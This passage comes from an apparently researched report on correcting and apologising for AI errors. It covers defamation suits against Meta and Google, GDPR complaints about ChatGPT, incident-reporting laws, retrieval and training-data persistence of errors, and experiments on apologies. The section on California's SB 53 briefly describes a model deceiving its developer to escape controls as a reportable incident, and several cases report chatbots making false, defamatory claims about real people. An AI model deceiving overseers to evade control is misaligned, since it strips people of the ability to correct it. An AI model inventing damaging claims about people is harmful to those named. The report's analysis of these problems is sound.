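This was a good apology by the standards of other AI companies. A senior executive made it under his own name, addressed it to the person harmed and admitted that an attempted fix had failed. xAI did none of these things for the people Grok insulted. But the apology to Starbuck came eight months after he found the problem, and only after he had sued.

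The two sides settled in August 2025. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reports that Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on preventing political bias in its AI and issued a joint statement with Kaplan. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* quotes him as looking forward to being "a voice for conservatives". Meta would be unlikely to offer such a role to someone without his following. The role might improve the chatbot's future answers, but people who had already read that Starbuck was a rioter would learn otherwise only if they followed the news.

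Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, and this case has produced a ruling on what happens when a company ignores a request to retract. He says he first complained in December 2023, publicly asking Google to correct statements by its chatbot Bard. A Google employee contacted him but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two notices to Google's legal department. He then recorded 22 statements by Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October, including false claims of sexual assault and criminal convictions.

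On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case. To win, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judge observed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that refusing to retract a falsehood can support an inference of actual malice. A written complaint may therefore strengthen a later lawsuit if the company ignores it. The ruling does not establish that Google did anything wrong, because at this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether Starbuck could possibly win.

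Outsiders know little about who has seen a chatbot's errors. Starbuck, for example, says he received a response from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call the system a habitual liar and then believe this figure. Google's argument is stronger, since a chatbot can easily invent a precise number, but only Google's records can show how many users received the statements.

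Other cases were still unresolved in 2026. In June, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, and Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking over $100 million for a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts afterwards, so the company, unlike Walters, can point to a loss. A prompt correction sent to the people who saw the summary might have prevented some of it.

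### The right to accurate personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate information about them corrected, whether or not it damages their reputation. An organisation must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 19, it must also tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. As written, this rule comes closer than anything in the other three areas of law to requiring organisations to notify everyone who saw a false answer.

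The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules through complaints about ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, concerned an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, but offered to block information about him in response to certain prompts, such as his name. OpenAI also warned in its privacy policy, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance".

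Blocking is a poor substitute for correction, because a filter on a public figure's name could hide the wrong birthday along with accurate information he may want people to find. OpenAI had a technical reason for its reply, because a language model does not store a birthday in a single place where an engineer can change it.

The second complaint involved a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine. It also asked the regulator to temporarily restrict OpenAI's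 use of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output.

Neither complaint had produced a decision at the last recorded update. Austria's regulator first tried to settle the Schrems complaint, then concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's regulator leads on OpenAI because the company has its European base in Dublin. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending that December. Ireland also took over Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

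The regulators may first have to decide whether the GDPR covers invented statements. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published by Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen in October 2026, argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks strong on this test, because the false story named him and presented the murders as fact.

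A court can still overturn a regulator's final decision. In 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. It had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same article notes that regulators have achieved more by applying pressure than through final decisions. OpenAI added a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

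### Reporting serious incidents to the government

Incident-reporting laws apply even when nobody complains. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply to large developers from January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits.

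| Law | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Individual reports stay confidential, and the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state will publish annual reports |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No general duty to publish |
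| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, which in practice also delays incident reporting for these systems. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

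The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines, because they exclude nearly all the errors in the earlier cases. Under SB 53, a developer must report a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with the model itself. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to escape controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law is similar. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have qualified.

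The EU's wider definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory system like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal. But the report would go to a public authority, and a parent wrongly accused of fraud would not automatically receive a copy.

If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable, the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police would have met California's deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. A 72-hour deadline gives the authorities time to limit the harm, but developers will often have to report before they know the cause. That is acceptable if they say they don't know it yet. West Midlands Police got into much more trouble by giving MPs a confident explanation that turned out to be false.

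### Why lawyers advise against apologising

An apology can be used as evidence, because courts generally let a claimant rely on an opponent's own statements. An apology that said "we misinformed you" would have helped to prove Moffatt's case. A company's liability insurance may also bar it from admitting fault without the insurer's consent.

In 2014 the US magazine Rolling Stone lost confidence in its story about a rape at the University of Virginia and added an apologetic note to the online article. A jury later treated the article with its note as a new publication and found the magazine liable for it. Techdirt's *Media Organizations (Correctly) Worry That Rolling Stone Verdict Will Make Saying Sorry* (2016) describes media organisations' fear that publishers would be punished for apologising. However, the magazine had left the discredited story online beneath the note, so the verdict is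 a stronger argument against keeping such a story online than against apologising for it.

Apology-protection laws prevent claimants from using certain apologies as evidence of fault. Most US states have such a law, often limited to medicine. Many of these laws, including California's, protect "I am sorry you were hurt" but not "I am sorry I hurt you". Smith would regard only the second as close to a real apology. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

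British Columbia's Apology Act goes further and, in almost any civil dispute, protects apologies that admit fault. It applied to Air Canada, so the airline could have told Moffatt "we are sorry, our chatbot misled you" without the tribunal treating those words as proof of liability. The employee's admission about "misleading words" was probably less well protected, because the Act covers expressions of regret and the quoted words contain none. Fear of liability was therefore a weak reason for Air Canada not to apologise. Moffatt's screenshot would have proved the error whether or not the airline apologised.

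Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether admitting mistakes increases claims. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, and some do not know that anyone made a mistake. In 2007 Studdert and colleagues predicted in the journal Health Affairs that telling these patients about the mistakes would probably lead to more lawsuits and higher costs.

The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering compensation when it was at fault, while defending care that it considered reasonable. In a 2010 study in Annals of Internal Medicine, Kachalia and colleagues compared its records from before and after the change. New claims fell by 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell by 65%, and average monthly liability costs by 59%. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in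 Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may not account for all of these declines.

A later study by Kachalia and colleagues, in Health Affairs (2018), compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Some of the adopting hospitals had better trends in claims and legal costs, and none had worse. This result is less impressive than the Michigan one but more reliable, and it still counts against the prediction that lawsuits would surge.

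Laws that only prevent apologies from being used as evidence seem to work less well. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined such laws in the US and found no substantial effect on claims against surgeons, while other doctors became more likely to face a lawsuit. One plausible explanation is that an apology alerts the patient to a mistake. The patient can then look for other evidence, and has more reason to do so if the doctor has offered no compensation.

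This suggests an organisation should offer a remedy when it apologises for an AI error, but the comparison with hospitals is imperfect. A hospital usually knows which patient it harmed and can investigate that person's treatment. A chatbot may give the same false answer to thousands of people, most of whom lose nothing. If the shop emailed all of them, it might hear from many customers who would not otherwise have complained. It could limit the cost by offering a fixed refund to anyone who bought opened goods during those two weeks and could not return them, and it could check claims against its sales records.

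## Why fixing a model leaves its earlier errors uncorrected

Fixing a model without telling customers does nothing for those who already have a false answer. The fix may also leave the error in other parts of the system.

### Where an error can persist

The false returns policy the chatbot gave could have come from several places. When the customer asks about returns, the chatbot's software adds the shop's standing instructions to her question. It may also search documents, such as the shop's help pages, and add the passages it finds. A language model then writes an answer using this text and its **weights**, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A filter may check the answer before she sees it. She can then forward it to a friend or post it online.

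| Where the error persists | In the shop's case | What can remove or correct it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers already given | The message promising a refund | A notice to the customer | The shop may not know who she is |
| Instructions and filters | A line that misstates the policy | New instructions or a new filter | A reworded question may get past the filter |
| Documents searched | Last year's returns page | Deleting, replacing or labelling the page | A duplicate may remain |
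| Trained weights | A tendency to describe the policy most shops have | Retraining or editing the model | The old answer may return when someone asks differently |
| Copies made by others | A screenshot or a forum post | A change by whoever holds the copy | Nobody knows where all the copies are |

Fixing an AI system changes only its later answers, so an organisation can correct earlier errors only by notifying the people who received them. If a customer has already acted on a wrong answer from a shop's system, editing the saved transcript would not undo what she did, and it would destroy her evidence of what she was told.

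### Instructions and filters

Changing a model's instructions is the quickest repair, because the model receives them afresh in each conversation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours of deciding that the model was too flattering. The repair lasts only while the new instructions stay in place, and xAI's trouble in July 2025 began when a code change restored old ones.

A filter blocks an answer without changing the model that produces it. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer and Brian Hood. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the filter did not correct any data. It also worked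 only in ChatGPT, so products from firms that used OpenAI's models directly could still produce the names and perhaps the false claims.

Users can easily get around a filter by accident if it responds only to particular wordings. In January 2026 Google removed its AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests, after the Guardian reported that they gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Google did this quietly and only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The Guardian found that searching for "lft reference range" still produced a summary, although Storyboard18 reports that checks several hours later found none for the variations tested. Someone who had already compared a blood test with the wrong range, and concluded that they were healthy, would not have learned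 of the error from a missing summary.

### Documents that the system searches

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A company can then change an answer by changing a page, without retraining the model. But adding a correct page may not be enough if the old one is still there, because the software usually ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well, so the software may retrieve the old one.

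An outdated document can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official position had changed. They asked models about these cases without any documents, kept the questions that each model answered correctly, and asked again with one outdated document attached. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Also telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. A shop normally wants its chatbot to follow the shop's documents, so the higher figures probably fit its situation better. Better models can make the same mistake, as an outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

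The best remedy Ahmed and colleagues tested was to state when the old information stopped applying. For 50 cases, they kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Dates alone made little difference. When the text gave an explicit end date for the old guidance, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. The shop should therefore delete its old returns page or write on it "This policy ended on 2 March". A publication date at the top would be much less reliable.

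### Research tools and retracted papers

Scientific retractions provide a good test of these systems, because a journal has already announced each one. In June 2025 journalists put questions based on 21 retracted medical-imaging papers to four AI research tools. All four cited some of the papers, and none mentioned a retraction. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) also asked each company for its response:

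| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 | What the company said or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, and was adding other sources |
| Perplexity | 11 | It does not claim to be "100% accurate" |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Consensus | 18 | It added retraction data from several sources, and cited only 5 of the papers in August |

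Consensus is the only one of the four with a measured improvement, and in August it was still citing about a quarter of the papers in the journalists' test. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers and found that Consensus handled none correctly, while ChatGPT 5 did best with eight. The August improvement may still be real, because the researchers used the July version of Consensus and a tool had to answer five questions correctly to pass, including why the journal had retracted the paper.

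Retraction data can also get lost between the search and the answer. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes testing several tools with a little-known retracted paper. Undermind mentioned the retraction when the title it had on file included the word "RETRACTED", but it had missed another paper's retraction when the word was absent. Other tools held a record marked as retracted and still summarised the paper without a warning. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave no warning when they summarised a PDF Tay had uploaded with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. Their "deep research" modes, which search the web at length, found the retraction notice.

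A tool that excluded every paper OpenAlex marks as retracted would avoid nearly all the older retracted papers. In a sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, OpenAlex had marked 392. No list of retractions is complete, and journals mark them inconsistently, so a tool's maker could reasonably excuse some missed retractions, but not most of them.

### Corrected errors in training data

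*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, October 2026) is the largest study of whether corrections reach training data. It examined official corrections to EU law, Internet standards and scientific papers. Gracia preregistered the study by writing down the method and predictions for each step before running it.

Gracia took official notices that replace one passage of EU law with another, and searched for both versions in a public collection of EU legislation used to train legal AI models. The search distinguished the versions in 2,082 cases, and in 1,989 of them (95.5%) the collection contained the error. Many of the corrections were minor, but 46 in a random sample of 100 changed something substantial, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French text of one directive set the minimum period for keeping certain records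 at one year instead of two.

Errors had also spread to other websites. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected EU errors in a large collection of French and Italian web pages, and 113 of these were on sites outside the EU's control. In a sample of English web pages, 60 of 2,321 verified errors in Internet standards still appeared, but only two did under a stricter rule about dates. A collection of scientific papers used for training contained about 12,200 retracted papers and did not mention the retraction for 79% of them.

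Gracia then asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on which version of a text they followed, without giving them any documents. The models committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 57 of those (45%) followed the erroneous one, about what guessing would produce. Only one answer was a form of "I don't know." When Gracia showed the models both passages without labels, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time. As in Ahmed and colleagues' study, large models used a correction well when the text they were given identified it.

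The study has weaknesses. An AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and classification, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia changed the search rule for EU law after the first version failed a check. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. The study does not show that the wrong answers came from these collections. Gracia predicted that a model trained on the legal collection would be more likely to prefer the erroneous passages than the model it was built from, but it was not.

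The main finding is still plausible, because the EU publishes specific corrections separately and leaves the original text in place, so anyone who copies the original gets the error without the correction. Gracia recommends giving each document in a training collection a field that links to its correction or retraction notice, so that developers can replace or label the text.

### What models know about retractions

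Models that cannot search the web rely on what they learned in training. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or had other reliability concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers high scores. When the researchers asked whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, the model gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time.

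These results are easy to overstate. Some of the 217 papers had only a correction or an expression of concern, and some retractions came after the model's training data ended. A claim from a retracted paper can also be true. Most importantly, the researchers asked the model about the papers' quality, so it might have contained information about the retractions without using it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this possibility by asking three models without web access whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. Their answers often noted that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests they were scanning the text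 they had been given. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. One model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, but the official notice contained no such accusation.

False alarms were rare in this test, at about one in 900 answers when the models had the full text of sound papers. They can be much more common for an author with many retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than almost any other researcher. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of those that had not been retracted. They may have associated retraction with Boldt's name more than with particular papers.

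### Changing the weights

A model trained on the correct information may still confirm its old answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models gave the new cure when asked to name it, but they answered yes when asked whether either the old cure or the new one was correct. None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong.

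A shop that tested such a model by asking "What is your returns policy?" would conclude that it had fixed the error. But the model might still tell a customer who asked "I can return opened headphones, can't I?" that she could. Developers should test a repair with both open and leading questions. They could also try training on sentences that explicitly reject the old answer, although Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

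Researchers have also developed ways to edit a single fact in a model's weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied two common methods, using edits such as changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. They looked for one small set of edited weights that would undo many different edits when switched off. Switching off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer brought back the original fact in 68% to 82% of new cases, so the edits had suppressed the old facts without erasing them. Changing one fact can also damage other knowledge. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating a fact made some correct answers about connected facts wrong, up to five links away.

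### Telling people who already have the answer

Suppose 200,000 people use a company's support chatbot, and it misinforms 0.5% of them, or 1,000 people. After fixing the error, the company can stay silent, put a notice on its website or message the affected people directly. If 2% of them see the notice, it would reach 20 people. If the company can identify and message 70% of them, and half of those open the message, direct messages would reach 350.

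| Response | Calculation | Misinformed people told | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Website notice | 2% of 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Direct messages | Half of 70% of 1,000 | 350 | 650 |

Direct messages reach over 17 times as many people as the notice, but still miss most of those affected. The percentages are invented, and a company with a login page might reach many more people. The company could also use both methods, since the notice might reach a few of the people the company cannot identify.

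The company could reach the same 350 people even if it had kept no conversations, only a list of users' email addresses. It could write to all 140,000 users it can identify, and about 70,000 would open the message, including the 350 who had received the false answer. The other 69,650 would be reading about an error that never affected them, and might ignore the next warning. With the conversations on file, the company could send only 700 messages and tell each person exactly which answer was wrong.

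In April 2020, Facebook began notifying people who had liked, commented on or reacted to false posts about COVID-19 (Axios, *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation*, 2020). The first alerts did not identify the post and linked only to reliable information, according to VentureBeat. Recipients therefore could not tell which belief to reconsider. Facebook later adopted more specific wording, which began "We removed a post you liked", according to Social Media Today.

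Such precision reduces customers' privacy. To send those 700 messages, the company must keep the conversations and contact details of 140,000 people, or 400 people for each one who reads the correction. Customers tell support chatbots about illnesses, debts and, in Moffatt's case, a death in the family. Staff could misuse these records, hackers could steal them and a court could order the company to hand them over. Deleting them quickly reduces the danger but also limits what the company can correct. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a company that deleted its records after 30 days could not trace an error it found that late.

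Alternatively, the user's own device can do the checking. Zotero, a program that stores researchers' references, warns users when a journal retracts a paper they have saved. According to Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration*, the program sends the server a partial identifier that could match hundreds or thousands of papers. The server returns the possible retractions, and the program looks for a match on the user's computer, so Zotero never learns which papers the user has.

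A chatbot app could warn users about false answers it had already given them if it saved conversations on the user's phone and gave each answer a number. The company would publish the numbers of answers it knew to be false, and the app would show a warning beside any that matched. The company would still need to keep the text of its answers to find the false ones, but it could store them without names or contact details. Some answers would still reveal who had asked the question, and users who had deleted the app would never see the warning.

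## Experiments on corrections and apologies by organisations

A company may prefer not to correct an error even when it can reach the people it misinformed, because a correction also alerts customers who never noticed the mistake. Researchers have tested how people respond when organisations and individuals admit, deny or apologise for errors. Many of these experiments concern news stories, job applicants and late car rides, so their results may not fully apply to errors made by AI systems.

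### The corrections dilemma

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed. It included a tweet from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an ISIS executioner. The tweet was adapted from a real one, and the CBC later retracted its reporting on the man's claims.

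Each person then saw a second feed. The researchers chose at random whether it contained the CBC's retraction, an outsider's tweet questioning the story, both or neither. Afterwards, people rated the accuracy of the claim and their trust in the CBC, each on a four-point scale. The table gives the differences from the group that saw neither message.

| Messages in the second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
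|---|---|---|
| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, question first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw the outsider's tweet and 19% of those who saw the CBC's retraction. The retraction made readers' beliefs much more accurate but slightly reduced their trust in the CBC, a trade-off that Freitag and colleagues call the corrections dilemma. Relative to the normal variation in people's answers, the gain in accuracy was over seven times as large as the loss of trust.

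The retraction probably worked better than the outsider's tweet because it was more definite. The CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, whereas the outsider only asked why anyone had relied on such a source. The comparison is realistic, since critics on social media can seldom prove that a story is false. But it does not show that people believe a news outlet more than a critic who says the same thing.

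Retracting the story before the outsider questioned it did not measurably protect the CBC's reputation. If the outsider had already raised doubts, retracting the story reduced trust in the CBC more than leaving the doubts unanswered did. These results on trust give editors little incentive to admit errors, which may be one reason newspapers correct so few of them.

However, some of the lost trust was probably undeserved. People who learn that a broadcaster relied on a doubtful source have a reason to trust it slightly less, and the comparison group trusted the CBC more partly because they didn't know about the problem. The experiment also used one story, from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured trust immediately, so it cannot show whether an outlet that corrects its mistakes for years earns a better reputation than one that hides them.

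### Why people learn less from a retraction

People who read a retraction may still give the withdrawn claim too much weight. *Retractions*, by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, studied this with a guessing game in which politics and loyalty to a particular source played no part. A box held one "truth ball", equally likely to be yellow or blue, and four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants saw the colour of each ball drawn from the box, then estimated the chance that the truth ball was yellow. Each ball went back into the box before the next draw.

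A yellow draw is weak evidence that the truth ball is yellow. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. Two yellow draws in a row raise the odds of a yellow truth ball from 1:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If the third draw is blue, the odds fall to 3:2, or 60%.

Sometimes the researchers replaced the third draw with a retraction, telling the participant that one of the earlier yellow draws had been a noise ball. That draw then provides no evidence, which leaves one informative yellow draw and odds of 3:2. The retraction should lower the estimate exactly as much as a blue draw would, but participants changed their estimates only about half as much. The response to retractions was similarly weak in several other versions of the game. Across all versions, 1,212 people took part.

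Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process than new evidence. A blue ball is evidence in itself, but to use a retraction, people must remember what the withdrawn evidence suggested and work out what to believe without it. The results support this explanation, as participants took longer over retractions, made larger errors and gave more varied answers. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw, since they could go back to their previous estimate.

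This supports corrections that supply the right answer. If a shop only tells customers to disregard what its chatbot said about returns, they have to work out the actual policy themselves. Telling them "We do not accept opened goods" gives them new information, which they will probably absorb more easily. The result for the latest draw also gives some support for correcting errors promptly, before people base other beliefs on them. But the game lasted under an hour, so it is a poor guide to errors that stand for months.

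### Apologising and denying

An organisation accused of an error can deny it instead of correcting it. Kim and colleagues compared denial with apology by asking 200 students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her references had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, she had allegedly done so because she did not know the tax rules (a competence violation) or on purpose (an integrity violation). She either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

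Apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned the job candidate's competence, and denial worked better when it concerned her integrity. This pattern appeared in the students' opinion of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their opinion of her competence or their willingness to put themselves at risk by relying on her. The results broadly fit the theory that people excuse one poor performance more readily than one dishonest act.

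In a second experiment, participants also saw evidence of whether the applicant was guilty. They trusted her more after an apology if she was guilty, and more after a denial if she was innocent. A guilty person who denies an accusation therefore risks losing more trust than an apology would have lost, if the evidence comes out. Even a denial made in good faith can turn out to be false, as happened when the chief constable of West Midlands Police had to withdraw his statement that his force had not used AI.

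People may judge companies differently from job applicants. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017) tested responses from a company accused of corruption and found that denial restored more trust than apology, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. This appears to conflict with Kim and colleagues' second experiment. People may expect less honesty from a company, or the two studies may have presented the evidence of guilt too differently to compare fairly.

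Neither result is a good reason for a guilty company to deny an accusation, because the denial would be a lie and any trust it preserved would be unwarranted.

The type of violation also affects whether accepting blame helps an organisation. *Verbal or Written?* (Gao and Yan, 2022) summarises earlier research which found that people respond better to an apology that accepts the blame after a competence violation, but better to one that blames circumstances after an integrity violation. So a company has most to gain from blaming circumstances when the public suspects it of bad values, which is also when the public most needs an honest account of who was responsible for each decision.

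### Apologies to late Uber riders

Students who only imagine hiring an accountant lose nothing if they trust the wrong one. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) instead tested apologies on 1.5 million customers of the ride-hailing company Uber and measured what they spent afterwards. The experiment ran for several months in 2017 in six of Uber's largest markets and covered riders whose trips took much longer than the app had predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes.

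An hour after the ride, Uber emailed every group of riders except a comparison group. Each email contained one of three apologies or no apology, and half of all the riders received a $5 coupon. The table shows how each group's later spending differed from that of riders who received neither an apology nor a coupon. These estimates adjust for differences between riders and cities and exclude the value of any coupons.

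| Apology | No coupon, after 7 days | No coupon, after 84 days | Coupon, after 7 days | Coupon, after 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | Comparison group | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated." | +0.7% | −0.9% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| "We know our estimate was off." | +0.6% | −0.6% | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| "We're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on." | −0.2% | −1.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |

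Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is clearer when the three apologies are taken together. Without a coupon, the apologies had no reliable effect in the first week and a slightly harmful effect by the twelfth. With a coupon, riders spent a little more, even after subtracting the coupon's value. Most of this increase seems to have come from the coupon, since in the first week it was as effective without an apology as with the best of the three.

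Halperin and colleagues had predicted that an apology would need to cost something. Any company can send an email for almost nothing, whether or not it intends to improve, so customers learn little from it. A coupon is better evidence of that intention, because a company that expects to lose its customers anyway has less reason to spend $5 on each of them. A coupon sent straight after a late ride had more effect than one sent at a random time.

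When riders had a second or third late trip during the experiment, the researchers varied whether those riders received another apology. Repeated apologies could leave Uber worse off than fewer apologies would have. The researchers argue that this is because an apology implies a promise to do better, so another late ride breaks the promise as well as delaying the passenger. A company that apologises each time its chatbot gives a false answer may face the same problem if the false answers continue.

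Halperin and colleagues estimated that a very late ride reduced a customer's later spending by 5% to 10%, so even the 1.5% gain from coupons recovered only 15% to 30% of the loss. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, one as its chief economist, but under their contract the company could not review the paper before publication.

The experiment is less informative about fuller apologies, because its sample wordings are brief and cheerful, and none explains the delay or dwells on how it affected the passenger. It also does not measure how much disclosing an error harms an organisation, because the riders could already see that they were late. Its most useful finding for AI errors is about compensation, and it agrees with evidence from hospitals, where programmes that combined apologies with payment did better than laws that only protected apologies.

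### When an algorithm makes the mistake

People may also judge an organisation differently if they think software caused the failure. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi tested this in eight studies, reported in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021). In each study, some participants learned that an algorithm had made an error and others that a human had. The researchers then measured participants' opinions of the organisation or their behaviour towards it. In four of the studies, they also tested whether the result changed when the algorithm or its task seemed more human.

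| Study | Failure and number of participants | Algorithm's error | Human error | More humanlike algorithm or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Charity advert blaming a "Chinese virus" (157) | 20.7 cents donated | 7.8 cents donated | Not tested |
| 1b | Bad financial advice to poor couples (233) | 3.19 suggestions offered | 2.49 suggestions offered | Not tested |
| 1c | Interrupted online task | More willing to repeat it | Less willing | Not tested |
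| 2 | Faulty cruise control in cars (251) | Rating of 4.59 | 4.17 | Not tested |
| 3 | Investment losses (372) | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.74 for an algorithm called Charles |
| 4 | Offensive posts on Twitter (310) | 4.76 | 4.20 | 4.21 for a machine-learning algorithm |
| 5 | Unfair university admissions (400) | 4.46 when it misused test scores | 3.99 | 3.76 when it judged personality, against 4.28 for staff |
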